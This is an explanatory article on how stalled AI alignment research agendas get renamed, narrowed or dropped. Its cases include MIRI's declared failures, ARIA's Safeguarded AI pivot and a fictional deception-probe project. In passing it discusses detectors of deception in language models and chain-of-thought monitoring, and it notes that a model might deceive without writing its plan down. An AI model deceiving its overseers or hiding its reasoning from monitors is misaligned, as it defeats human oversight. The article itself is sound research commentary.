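# Quiet renaming and reframing of stalled research agendas in AI alignment

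## What counts as quietly renaming a research agenda?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, including future systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Researchers organise much of this work into agendas. An agenda is a programme of work, usually spanning several papers and several people, with a stated aim and some reason to expect the work to achieve it. When an agenda stalls, the researchers sometimes publish an account of what went wrong. In other cases the work gets a new name, a smaller aim or a successor, and nobody states what became of the original aim. "Quiet renaming" is a loose term for this second outcome, covering anything from a change in name only to the abandonment of a goal.

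Alignment researchers habitually name their agendas and group themselves by those names. The *Research Agendas* index page on LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish, collects about 180 posts, and laboratories and non-profits do the same. In *Returning to ARC*, for instance, the executive director of the non-profit Alignment Research Center summarizes "ARC's research agenda" as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, then using them to detect and address misalignment.

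### The four parts of an agenda

A research agenda has four parts, and any one of them can change without the others. The original aim is the goal the founders gave in their earliest dated public statement. The success criterion is the observable result that would show they had achieved it. The theory of change is the series of steps by which the research should reduce risk from AI, including who would use the result and what harm that would prevent. The method is the work the researchers actually do.

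Funders outside the field ask for much the same things. DARPA, the US defence research agency, assesses every proposed programme using eight questions known as the *Heilmeier Catechism*. They cover what the proposers are trying to do, why their approach should succeed where current practice falls short, and what difference success would make. The last is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success.

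The yearly reviews of alignment research don't list the result that would show that an agenda had worked. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the second in the series, typically gives an agenda a one-sentence summary, a theory of change, some names, a headcount, outputs, critiques and funders. An agenda's founding papers may still state a success criterion, but a reader who relies on the reviews won't see it.

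Suppose that a small group announces in January 2023 that it will build a tool to detect any deception in a language model. Its method is to train probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, on examples of true and false answers. Its success criterion is that the probes flag all of 1,000 planted lies from models the group has never worked with, and no more than 1 per cent of honest answers. Its theory of change is that developers will run the tool before release and hold back any model that sets it off.

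The group is fictional, but lie detection is a real research area. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has an entry for "lie and deception detectors", which estimates that 10 to 50 people work on them and includes auditing models before deployment among their uses. Its claim that detectors "could flag suspicious behavior" is more modest than the fictional group's claims. The entry also records the standing criticisms that strategic deception is hard to tell from a low-level reflex and that it is unclear whether a model playing the part of a liar intends to deceive anyone.

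### Why an agenda is hard to declare dead

A group working on the invented agenda might hypothesize that its probes will catch at least 95 per cent of the lies in a test set. If the probes catch only 80 per cent, the hypothesis is false, but the agenda survives. The group could reasonably suspect that the training examples were too narrow or the probes too simple, and keep "detect any deception" as its goal. Without a deadline, it can always say that it has not reached that goal yet.

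Scientists in general behave this way, and they are often right to. *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), lecture slides on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes, describes how researchers keep a programme's basic ideas when something goes wrong and modify the less fundamental ones around them. The slides add that programmes do sometimes end, but rarely because of one bad result.

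An agenda without a leader has nobody with the standing to announce that it has ended. *Methodology*, the notes on how the 2025 review was put together, treats an agenda as an abstraction that spans papers and organisations in a "messy many-to-many relation". Similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may hold one together. Agendas range from Anthropic's work on circuits, which the reviewers call very coherent, to the everyday work of nudging models by adjusting their outputs, which they call leaderless.

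The end of a team's name doesn't show whether the team or its agenda has also ended, and readers can disagree about this even when the agenda is prominent. The 2024 review has a "Graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive, which includes "The name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'". A commenter asked whether the team had ended as well as the name. The reply was that the team's members had changed, with some overlap, and that a relevant continuation existed elsewhere in OpenAI. The commenter doubted that OpenAI was still pursuing the team's stated goal, but the two agreed that the agenda was still active in the wider community.

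### Four kinds of change

By early 2025, the fictional group's probes catch 900 of the 1,000 planted lies in the models used to develop them, but only 600 in unfamiliar models. They also flag dialogue that a model writes for a dishonest character in a story. The agenda has stalled, and the group could respond in several ways.

It could rename the project "honesty monitoring" and keep the same probes, test and promise. This is relabelling, where the name changes but the work and the aim stay the same. Relabelling is common and mostly harmless. In a comment on the 2024 review, the researcher behind the entry "Altair agent foundations" said he was now calling the work "Dovetail research". He had not yet written the new name anywhere public, and he suggested listing it so that people could find the work later.

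A new name alone is therefore poor evidence that an agenda has changed. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that behavioural testing cannot verify the safety claims that governments now want verified, counts the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute among the signs of a "retreat" from verification. It also acknowledges that each of the institutional shifts it lists "has an independent cause", and its argument rests on several shifts in the same direction. Finding out whether a single renamed body or project has dropped an aim still requires comparing its work before and after the renaming.

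The group could instead keep its probes and announce that it now wants to find useful signals of deception. This is narrowing, in which the work continues under a smaller or easier aim. The new aim sounds like the old one, and the papers may look much the same, but the success criterion is much easier to meet. A probe that catches 600 lies in 1,000 is a useful signal, but it misses 400 that the original test required it to catch.

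The theory of change has also shifted, which is easier to miss. Under the original aim, a developer who runs the tool and sees no alarm has grounds to release the model. Under the new aim, only an alarm carries much weight, because the probes miss 400 of every 1,000 lies. The developer can use them to decide what to investigate further, which may be valuable, but can't use them to clear a model for release, which was how the agenda was going to reduce risk.

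A third option is to close the probe project and open a new one that looks for planned deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If the group presents this as the next phase of its deception work, the new project is a successor programme, meaning new work offered as a continuation of an earlier agenda. Whether it can still meet the original aim of detecting "any deception" depends on whether a model can deceive people without writing the plan down. If a model can, the group has given up that aim, even if many of the same people are involved.

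Shard theory, which models an agent's motives as an ensemble of separate influences, or "shards", shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a new agenda continues an old one. The first of the yearly maps, published in 2023, listed shard theory under its own name. The 2024 review listed "(Descendents of) shard theory" and remarked that it was "now more of an empirical ML [machine learning] agenda". Although the label and method had changed, both entries gave the same theory of change, word for word. A reader would have to go to the papers to find out whether it still described the work.

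Finally, the group could let the agenda lapse without notice. The web page stays up, but no new papers appear and the researchers take other jobs. This is the hardest change to observe, since the only evidence is the absence of public activity. In 2023 Gavin's map included an Anthropic agenda called externalised reasoning oversight, which aimed to train models to print their actual reasoning in readable language so that overseers could check it. The 2024 review moved the agenda to a list headed "Agendas without public outputs this year", which was separate from the Graveyard. The 2025 review had an entry on chain of thought monitoring, the supervision of models through their written reasoning, with 17 outputs. Work on the idea clearly continued, but the listings do not show whether the Anthropic agenda lapsed or dissolved into the larger effort.

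### Giving up an aim, and saying so

People usually care about whether the researchers gave up, and knowing which of these things happened does not settle that. The fictional group might narrow its aim because it has concluded that no probe will ever catch every lie. Or it might narrow its aim for two years because it needs good signals before it can build a good detector, fully intending to return to the 1,000 lies. The second change is an evolution, meaning that it either keeps the original aim in reach or replaces it for reasons that the researchers give and support. A retreat gives up the original aim because the work was not reaching it.

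Whether a research agenda has retreated from its original aim and whether anyone said so are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers can occur. A change is declared if it comes with a statement of what became of the original aim, and quiet otherwise. People often conflate the two questions by assuming that every retreat is quiet and every quiet change is a retreat.

| | Evolution | Retreat |
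|---|---|---|
| Declared | The group writes that it will work on signals first, explains why a full detector needs them, and says when it will rerun the original test. | The group writes that it no longer expects probes to detect any deception, publishes the results that changed its mind, and stops or turns to signals. |
| Quiet | The group publishes only on signals for two years, with no explanation, then returns to the original test with better probes. | The group publishes only on signals, never runs the original test again, and leaves the 2023 announcement online as it was. |

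In a declared retreat, researchers openly admit that a bet failed, and a field that punishes such admissions will see fewer of them. Quiet evolution is harder to identify, because during those two years an outsider reading the group's papers could not have told it apart from a quiet retreat. Researchers who replace an aim for good reasons but never state them do not meet the definition of an evolution. Some endings are neither retreats nor evolutions. If the group ran out of money while its probes were still improving, it dropped its aim, but not because the aim was out of reach.

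Psychologists and management scholars similarly distinguish secret from open changes to single hypotheses. Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) named the practice of hypothesising after the results are known, in which a researcher presents a hypothesis formed after seeing the data as if it had come first. In *Harking, Sharking, and Tharking* (2017), Hollenbeck and Wright found no justification for doing this secretly, but argued that doing it transparently can make scientific inquiry more effective. Rubin, a psychologist, also counts removing hypotheses after the fact as part of the practice, which is closer to abandoning a research aim. He notes that researchers may or may not disclose the removal to their readers.

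Quietly renaming an agenda is only partly like passing off a late hypothesis as an early one. A paper that passes off a hypothesis this way contains a false statement about the order of events. But an agenda's old aim is stated in an older document, perhaps by other people, so every sentence in the new document can be true while readers learn nothing about what happened to that aim.

### What "quiet" does and does not imply

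A renaming is "quiet" if someone looked for a public statement of what became of the original aim and did not find one. The word does not imply dishonesty. The researchers may have told their funders in private or thought the change too obvious to mention, or the person who would have written the account may have left. The remark by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that "most people pivot quietly" describes a habit, which need not be planned.

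A statement counts only if it concerns the agenda's aim. Gavin's map opens with the complaint that the field lacks common knowledge of what people have abandoned or renamed. It describes the change from the research organisation Ought to its successor, Elicit, as "a pivot/spinoff of some sort", quotes a line saying that most former Ought staff were now at the new organisation, and adds "details unclear". The quoted line explains where most of the staff went but not what became of Ought's original aim, though a fuller account may exist elsewhere.

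That last possibility is a reason to use the maps themselves with care. The 2023 map drew on public documents and some private correspondence. The 2024 and 2025 reviews rest on public information only, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reports about two hours of work per entry. One reader pointed out that the three outputs listed under his own group's agenda had working links but made-up titles, and that the listed critique did not seem to exist. The reviewers did check most of the silent or inactive agendas with people involved in them, so those listings are better than guesses. Still, a change that looks quiet in a survey may have been clearly announced in a blog post that the surveyors missed, and only a search of the agenda's own documents can rule that out.

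## Why would a stalled agenda get a new name instead of an end?

A group may have both sound and self-interested reasons for continuing a stalled agenda under a new name. Most of the evidence about these reasons comes from outside alignment research, in studies of a medical charity, nanotechnology, health funding and company accounts.

### Failure is ambiguous

The fictional lie-detection group's probes caught only 600 of the 1,000 planted lies in unfamiliar models. The group may have executed the idea poorly, for example by training the probes on too narrow a set of examples. The problem may be harder than it looked and need ten years of work instead of two. Or the theory may be wrong, and different models may share no internal sign of lying.

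The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906, and philosophers now call it the Duhem problem. A hypothesis predicts very little by itself. To get a prediction from "models share an internal sign of lying", the group must also assume that its probes can detect the sign and that its training examples contain real lies. If the predicted result does not occur, it follows only that the hypothesis and the assumptions are not all true, so the group can always keep the hypothesis by giving up at least one assumption.

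Researchers can often narrow this down by testing the extra assumptions separately. The group could train new probes on a much wider set of examples. If those also caught only 600 lies, poor training data would be a less plausible explanation. It could also build a model with a known internal sign of lying and check whether the probes find it. But these tests take months, and a group that has lost interest in its first idea has little reason to find out why it was wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, was still uncertain why its research had failed when it announced the failure. Persisting with a stalled agenda is sometimes right, too. Neural networks were out of favour for years before they succeeded, partly under the new name "deep learning".

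Governments can protect a promise in the same way. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) recounts Kornelia Konrad's research on the "information superhighway", a slogan of the early 1990s that led government agencies and cities to invest in projects. When the projects failed, the investors blamed chance circumstances and funded more projects instead of reconsidering the promise.

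A stopping rule limits how long this can go on. In January 2023 the fictional group could have written that it would end the project unless its probes caught at least 950 of the 1,000 lies in unfamiliar models by January 2025. The rule would not show why the project failed, and it might end a good project a year too early. But the group would have decided what to do about a bad result before it had one to explain away. Few alignment agendas have such a rule. Entries in the yearly reviews typically give neither a deadline nor a condition for stopping, though OpenAI's superalignment project had a four-year goal.

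### Organisations outlive their aims

When an agenda fails, the group behind it still has salaries to pay, donors who trust it and people who work well together. Finding another aim is often easier than disbanding. Sociologists call it "succession of goals" when an organisation replaces an aim that it has achieved or can no longer pursue.

David Sills explored the idea in *The Volunteers* (1957), his study of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation eventually had to work out what to do with its volunteers' energy once they had done their job. On 12 April 1955 its head, Basil O'Connor, announced the success of the Salk vaccine. An oral history at Columbia University records that when reporters asked what would come next,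 he called mental health the country's greatest problem and said the foundation was considering moving into that field.

The foundation turned to arthritis and birth defects instead. A newspaper report held by Utah Digital Newspapers describes the foundation's plan for an organised force "flexible enough" to take on new health problems while continuing to care for polio patients as long as they needed it. According to the charity's own history, it officially became the March of Dimes in 1979, long after its aim had changed.

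Sills's case differs from a stalled agenda because the foundation had succeeded. O'Connor could discuss a new aim on the day he declared victory over the old one, with no failure to explain. A group whose aim has failed has just as many staff to keep, but no success to announce. The polio foundation is therefore good evidence that organisations look for new work when the old work ends, but not that they hide failures. People also grow attached to ideas they have spent years on, and most would rather look consistent than admit they were wrong.

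### Labels bring money and recruits

Rip and Voß use "umbrella term" for a label, such as "nanotechnology" or "sustainability research", that covers many kinds of research and ties them to something society wants. Scientists can apply for money under the label, and policymakers can use it to justify the spending. The label can be useful to both without describing the work very precisely.

In the 1990s, many scientists working at the nanoscale were happy to call their field materials science or supramolecular chemistry. After President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, other governments began to compare their own spending and worry about falling behind. Scientists then emphasized nanotechnology more in their funding proposals. Research institutes put the word in their names, as some had already done. Publishers had launched 18 "nano" journals by 1998 and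 165 by 2010. The 1986 Nobel Prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope now appears among the field's highlights, though neither the press release nor the winners' speech mentioned nanotechnology.

Some of the scientists were frank about their motives. In *Toxicology as a nanoscience?*, a German toxicologist told interviewers that a grant application containing the word "nano" was much more likely to succeed than one containing "ultrafine". Another thought that the European Union would regard a proposal on ultrafine dust as "old hat". Funders were also usually more generous towards research on manufactured nanoparticles than on particles from combustion, so a toxicologist seeking this money might have had to study different particles as well as use a different word.

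Eric Drexler, who had popularised "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, saw mostly relabelling. "Work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology," he complained in *nano a gigantic label* (2003), a news article. He had a stake in the matter, because he wanted researchers to pursue molecular manufacturing, the aim he had attached to the name, and little if any of the new money went to such projects. His vision had helped to bring people into the field, including Richard Smalley, who later became one of his critics. Yet Rip and Voß report that once the label was valuable, it became common in the mainstream to dismiss molecular manufacturing as science fiction.

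The next development was closer to the renaming of a stalled agenda. Promoters of nanotechnology had promised a third industrial revolution, but major innovations came slowly, and venture capitalists began to withdraw after the mid-2000s. Attention then moved to "green nanotechnology" as the real promise. Rip and Voß interpret this as a way to win back public and investor interest.

Interviews and anecdotes cannot show how common relabelling is. Measuring it requires comparing the wording of research with the research itself, and few have tried. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) came fairly close in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*. They used software to sort health project descriptions and the resulting publications by type of research. In the European Union's programme for 2008–2014, basic biomedical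 research had about the same share of projects as most other types. Under the next programme, which put more emphasis on society's needs, its share of projects fell below 5 per cent, while its share of publications fell by much less. Among life-science grants from the European Research Council, which sets no topics, basic research stayed above 80 per cent of projects throughout.

The gap between descriptions and publications would be expected if applicants had presented basic research as something more practical, but it could also have arisen without any relabelling. Proposals describe the purpose of the work and papers describe its findings, and Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues warn that this difference in genre may affect the classification. They also compared whole programmes, so their figures do not show whether any one team renamed its work.

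In March 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told its staff to review awards for language about diversity, equity and inclusion. If an award contained such language but did not support such activities, staff were to request a version without it. In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) followed 5,461 continuing awards whose summaries contained terms from a list that the NIH later used for screening. A year later, 39.7 per cent of the summaries contained none of those terms. The year before, this had happened to 4 of 5,242 summaries.

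Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic population. In 20, only the wording had changed, but in 49 the edit had recast an aim or another part of the study that concerned the population. It is less clear whether the research changed too. Of 45 clinical trials linked to summaries that had dropped a population's name, 7 stopped naming that population in their eligibility criteria, compared with 5 of 105 trials linked to unchanged summaries. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

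These edits show how far a funder's preferences can alter the documents an outsider would use to follow an agenda, but they are not evidence of researchers covering up a failure, because the NIH required them. The NIH uses software to count its spending on minority health from the text of awards. Among continuing projects in that category, 99.4 per cent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 15.7 per cent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. Someone who relied on the count would have concluded that the research had ended, although the projects were still funded.

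A new label can eventually change the work as well. *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research* (Jung and Lee, 2013) examined nanotechnology patents filed between 1996 and 2007. After the US National Nanotechnology Initiative began, American universities drew more on knowledge from industry and narrowed the scope of their research, compared with other research institutions. They also became less likely to produce breakthroughs. If a group renames an old agenda to attract funding, the funding may therefore change the group's aim.

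Nobody knows how often alignment researchers rename agendas to suit funders, but they have a clear incentive to do so. If a funder invites proposals on "monitoring", the fictional group will have a better chance of funding if it describes its work as "honesty monitoring" than as a lie-detection project that missed its target.

### Silence can pay

None of this explains why a group would change course without saying what became of the old aim. A 1985 model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye suggests one reason. Dye asked when a company's managers would keep bad news from investors, given that investors can interpret silence as a bad sign. He concluded that silence works as long as some managers really have nothing to report.

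The model applies to research with a few changes of wording. A programme has a clear result with probability q. The result's value v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (hopeless) and 1 (complete success). The researchers can report the result truthfully or stay silent, and they want outsiders to think as well of the programme as possible. Outsiders know q, but when the researchers are silent, outsiders cannot tell whether there is no result yet or a bad one.

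Outsiders therefore value every silent programme at the average value of all the silent ones. Call this average t. A programme whose result is better than t gains by speaking, and one whose result is worse gains by keeping quiet, so t is also the cutoff between them. The silent programmes then include a fraction 1 − q of all programmes that have no result, worth 1/2 on average, and a fraction qt that have a result below the cutoff, worth t/2 on average. Setting the average of this mixture equal to t gives

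t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

This rearranges to qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, whose positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

Suppose there are 400 programmes and q is 3/4, so 300 have a result and 100 do not. The cutoff is (1/2 − 1/4) ÷ 3/4, or 1/3. The 100 programmes without a result and the 100 with a result below 1/3 all report nothing. Half of all programmes are therefore silent, and half of those have a bad result. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent programme at 0.33. A programme with a result of 0.2 gains from this, while the programmes with no result lose, because they are worth 0.5 on average.

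Jung and Kwon developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), where the same doubt about what managers know leads to partial disclosure. How much outsiders should read into silence depends heavily on q:

| Probability of having a result (q) | Cutoff (t) | Programmes that are silent | Silent programmes holding a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
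| 0.36 | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |

If q rises as programmes get older, silence from an agenda means little after one year but is a bad sign after ten.

The model's central assumption fits research agendas well, because most have no deadline for a result. Other assumptions fit badly, since outsiders don't know q and few agendas produce a result that everyone would score the same way. Because of the Duhem problem, even the researchers may not know whether their result is bad. Many groups that would count as hiding something under the model sincerely believe that they have nothing conclusive to report.

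Dye's managers also have only two options, to reveal the result or to say nothing. A research group can instead say nothing about the old aim while publishing steadily on a new one. Outsiders who see a stream of papers may not notice that the group has stopped mentioning the old aim. If they go on valuing that aim at 0.5, as though the programme were unfinished, every group with a result below 0.5 does better by not mentioning it. With q at 3/4, the proportion of all programmes hiding a result rises from 25 per cent to 37.5 per cent.

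A deadline makes silence harder to excuse. If everyone knows that the fictional group had to run its test on the 1,000 planted lies by January 2025, then q is close to 1 after that date, and outsiders will take silence as a sign of a poor score. Even a group with a mediocre score will then publish it, so that outsiders don't assume its score is worse. Outsiders will then assume an even lower score from any group that stays silent, which gives the next-worst group the same reason to publish. This only works if the test gives a definite answer. If the deadline is for "substantial progress", the group can still call its results promising but inconclusive.

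An audit helps even if the auditor learns only that a result exists, not what it is. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye let investors sometimes find out whether a firm had received information, and showed that the cutoff for disclosure falls as this becomes more likely. In the example with q at 3/4, suppose that outsiders have an even chance of learning whether a silent programme has a result. If they learn that it does, they value the programme at t/2, the average of the results that programmes withhold. This makes silence riskier, so the cutoff falls from 0.33 to about 0.23, and the share of programmes hiding a result falls from 25 per cent to about 17 per cent. A funder could get some of this effect by asking whether the group ever ran the original test.

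The model's least realistic assumption is that researchers care only about how outsiders value their programme. Under that assumption, nobody with a result below the cutoff would ever volunteer it. But some research groups do announce that their main approach has failed, even though doing so clearly hurts them. They may value honesty for its own sake, want to save others from repeating the work, or expect funders to trust them more next time.

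## What does a declared change look like? MIRI and Safeguarded AI

Two organisations have announced large changes of direction and left documents that outsiders can compare. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based in Berkeley, California, announced in December 2020 that its main project had largely failed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, cancelled one part of its Safeguarded AI programme in late 2025 and published a new plan for the rest in May 2026. Both changes count as declared because each organisation explained what had become of its original aim. Outsiders can check far more from ARIA's documents than from MIRI's.

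### MIRI gives up on its main project

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to new research directions, which it described publicly in 2018 only in general terms. It was seeking "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and parts of cognition that could be transparent to people, and it was experimenting with specific alignment problems. MIRI kept most of the work private by default, so outsiders had to rely on its yearly updates. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but also disappointment with the concrete results.

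A year later MIRI (2020) reported that its senior staff had become more pessimistic. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the research he was most excited about had tried to find practical foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks. He wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

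Soares did not know why. MIRI might have carried out the project badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong, the same three possibilities that the fictional lie-detection group faced. He stopped because he thought alignment researchers were working against a deadline, the arrival of AI as capable as people, and that a project moving too slowly to meet it should make way for one with a better chance. This was a kind of stopping rule, although MIRI had not set a date in advance.

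After the decision, some staff left, some turned to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the project, because many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. MIRI also decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter and to wait until it had firmer plans to present to donors. It had already received about $6.4 million that year, against expected spending of slightly more than $7.4 million. Admitting the failure was therefore less risky for MIRI than for a group about to run out of money, but MIRI still told donors about it before asking them for more.

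Nine days later, MIRI summarised the update in its newsletter, saying that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected", was "scaling back" the research, and was looking for approaches more likely to succeed. None of this contradicts Soares, since a few people were still working on the project and the full update opens by describing "limited progress". But someone who read only the newsletter would have thought the project was going slowly, not that its leaders believed it had largely failed. Anyone surveying research agendas from newsletters could easily record this declared retreat as a quiet narrowing.

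Readers were also confused about what MIRI had given up. Its older research, known as agent foundations, uses mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, handle uncertainty about logic and reason about systems smarter than itself. One reader wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that the organization was scaling back only the directions begun in 2017 and was still pursuing the older work.

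They were using the term differently. The reader meant any attempt to understand agency at a basic level, which would include the 2017 project, while the employee meant only MIRI's original agenda and the work that grew directly out of it. MIRI had adopted the name "agent foundations" partly to distinguish that agenda from another it published in 2016, and it never gave the 2017 project a more distinctive name than "new research directions". It is harder to declare that an agenda has ended without an agreed name for it.

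### Learning from a failure nobody else saw

The 2020 statement told outsiders that two senior researchers who had seen the private results, and had good reason to want the project to succeed, no longer thought it deserved their main effort. That evidence should make anyone planning a similar project a little less confident.

But MIRI did not describe a theorem, program or experiment that had gone wrong, so outsiders could not tell which of Soares's three explanations was right. This matters because another group should try again if MIRI executed a good idea badly, but would waste years doing so if the theory was wrong.

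MIRI had not published a success criterion either. The fictional group had a test that a critic could rerun, but Soares measured failure by how much hope he and Yudkowsky had left, which only they could judge. Outsiders can't tell whether "steady progress" was a fair description in December 2019 or the project had already stalled.

There can be good reasons to keep alignment research private, because an insight into how to build controllable AI might also help someone build more powerful AI that people can't control. But when private research fails, other researchers learn that something didn't work without learning what it was. MIRI also wrote that it might carry ideas from the project into later plans "in a different form". If it did, outsiders would have had little chance of recognising them.

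Secrecy would also have made the failure easy to hide. When a group that publishes regularly abandons a project, outsiders may notice that the papers have stopped. MIRI had published little about the 2017 project, so it could have dropped the work and kept issuing vague updates. Dye's model of disclosure predicts that a group in that position would keep quiet. That MIRI spoke up is a good reason to trust its later reports more, even though this one contained little that others could use.

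A failure of organisation is much easier to explain. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, reports that 298 people signed up for an alignment research event of up to five weeks and about 15 took part. The event started two weeks late. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, found that nobody else on the team could write it, and lost several days to custom reviewing software. Guides to the research topics also took much longer to write than expected. Next time, the team will promise feedback to only the first 50 applicants and allow at least three months to prepare.

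The "program" in the title is an event, not a research agenda. The mistakes were practical, so the organiser could name causes and remedies more confidently than Soares could. The response was encouraging, and one commenter thought that failing visibly was valuable because it showed others what to avoid and made them less afraid of embarrassment.

### MIRI turns to policy

In 2024 MIRI announced a bigger change. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, who had also written the 2020 update, expected policy and communications to take priority over research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the problem far better. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It also saw more chance of government action, because the release of ChatGPT had led many more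 people, including policymakers, to discuss the danger.

In 2020 MIRI gave up on its own preferred route to a technical solution. By 2024 it doubted that anyone's route would work in time, though it continued to fund some research, including technical alignment work. The 2024 announcement is easier for outsiders to assess, because people publicly debate both the slow progress of alignment research and the prospects for regulation. Some readers praised MIRI's humility, while one predicted that it would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

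### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme began with a detailed public plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that the usual ways of checking an AI model could not establish that it was safe. Developers test the model on a finite set of questions, or ask skilled people to provoke it into doing something dangerous. These tests can reveal problems, but developers who find none have learned very little about the inputs nobody tried.

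David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a mathematical guarantee instead, which would put an upper limit on the probability of harm across an infinite range of starting conditions. He proposed a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI agent act only within limits that people had agreed for a particular use. Building one would take three steps:

1. AI models help human experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid, and a precise specification of what counts as harm.
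2. An AI system searches for a proof that a given controller will keep the probability of harm below the agreed limit. A much simpler program then checks the proof.
3. Developers train the controller in a way that makes such proofs easier to find.

People don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker in the second step will reject the proof if it is faulty. But they do have to trust the model of the world. If it leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the proof will not cover that failure, so Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the models.

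Dalrymple also said what would count as success. By the end of the programme, a safeguarded system should improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow domain, where full deployment is estimated to be worth billions of pounds. His examples included balancing electricity grids and planning clinical trials.

The theory of change was more ambitious. Dalrymple used a simple game to model whether governments and companies would commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. Their choice depended on how many years of research this would take and how much of unrestricted AI's economic value they could get in the meantime. He estimated that people currently expected 30 years and 3 per cent, which made cooperation undesirable even if everyone joined in. A successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per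 cent, turning the game into a "stag hunt", in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. The demonstration was meant to persuade people that this was possible.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas:

- Technical Area 1 would build the mathematical language, the software and the proof checker.
- Technical Area 2, machine learning, would train a controller with proven safety limits that outperformed uncertified ones, at least in simulation.
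- Technical Area 3 would get an organisation to use such a system in practice.

Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would be worthwhile, and that success in all three would show a way to make transformative AI safe.

### Cancelling the machine-learning area

In June 2025 the plan was still intact. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, offered £18 million, almost a third of the programme's £59 million, to a single non-profit organisation that would do all the machine-learning work. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals. Applicants had to show that outside funders had promised at least another £3.6 million. The other areas depended on the winner, which was due to approve the software requirements in 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027.

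Applications closed on 1 October. On 28 November ARIA published an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), in which Dalrymple explained why it had abandoned the selection. General-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and many of the capabilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would probably arrive soon anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less. He had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

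Publishing this was unusually candid, since few funders describe how they cancelled an £18 million competition around the time that applications closed. Dalrymple also gave some evidence for the explanation, citing measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and referring to a trend across the last four or five leading models.

But it leaves two questions open. Dalrymple expected "many" of the capabilities, not all, to arrive by default. One of the area's four objectives was to train controllers that others could certify as safe, each with a more cautious backup controller for cases where verification failed. Better general-purpose models might make this easier, but that doesn't mean anyone will do it. Dalrymple also said he expected to choose nobody because the work was becoming less valuable, but outsiders who haven't seen the applications can't tell whether any of them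 was good enough.

Early in 2026 ARIA changed the applications area as well. It announced on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had cancelled the next call for projects on physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the area's main focus. Existing projects would run to their planned end. ARIA also admitted that events had disproved a hypothesis behind the original plan, namely that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. If anyone can use a dangerous model through an ordinary chat service, offering a safer way to use it protects people much less.

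Alignment researchers seldom name a hypothesis they relied on and then declare it false. The hypothesis declared false here was about what AI developers would do, and rejecting it leaves open whether anyone can build a working gatekeeper.

### The second thesis

In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, published *Safeguarded AI*, a full replacement for the 2024 plan. She first restated the old aim, which was to show that AI could be useful in critical domains under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. She then gave two reasons for changing it. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA had moved the £18 million to the tools in Technical Area 1. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient.

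Nora Ammann linked to the 2024 thesis, which keeps the original baseline on record and lets anyone compare the two plans.

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that a gatekeeper can make many valuable uses of powerful AI safe | Use AI to make mathematical modelling and proof fast and broad enough to check what AI produces |
| Success criterion | Improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness, in at least one narrow domain | Produce credible examples of AI-assisted proof on important systems, and the tools that make them possible |
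| Theory of change | A demonstration creates a consensus, and governments and companies agree to use powerful AI only with guarantees | Verified software and infrastructure make society more resilient, and other people build on the tools |
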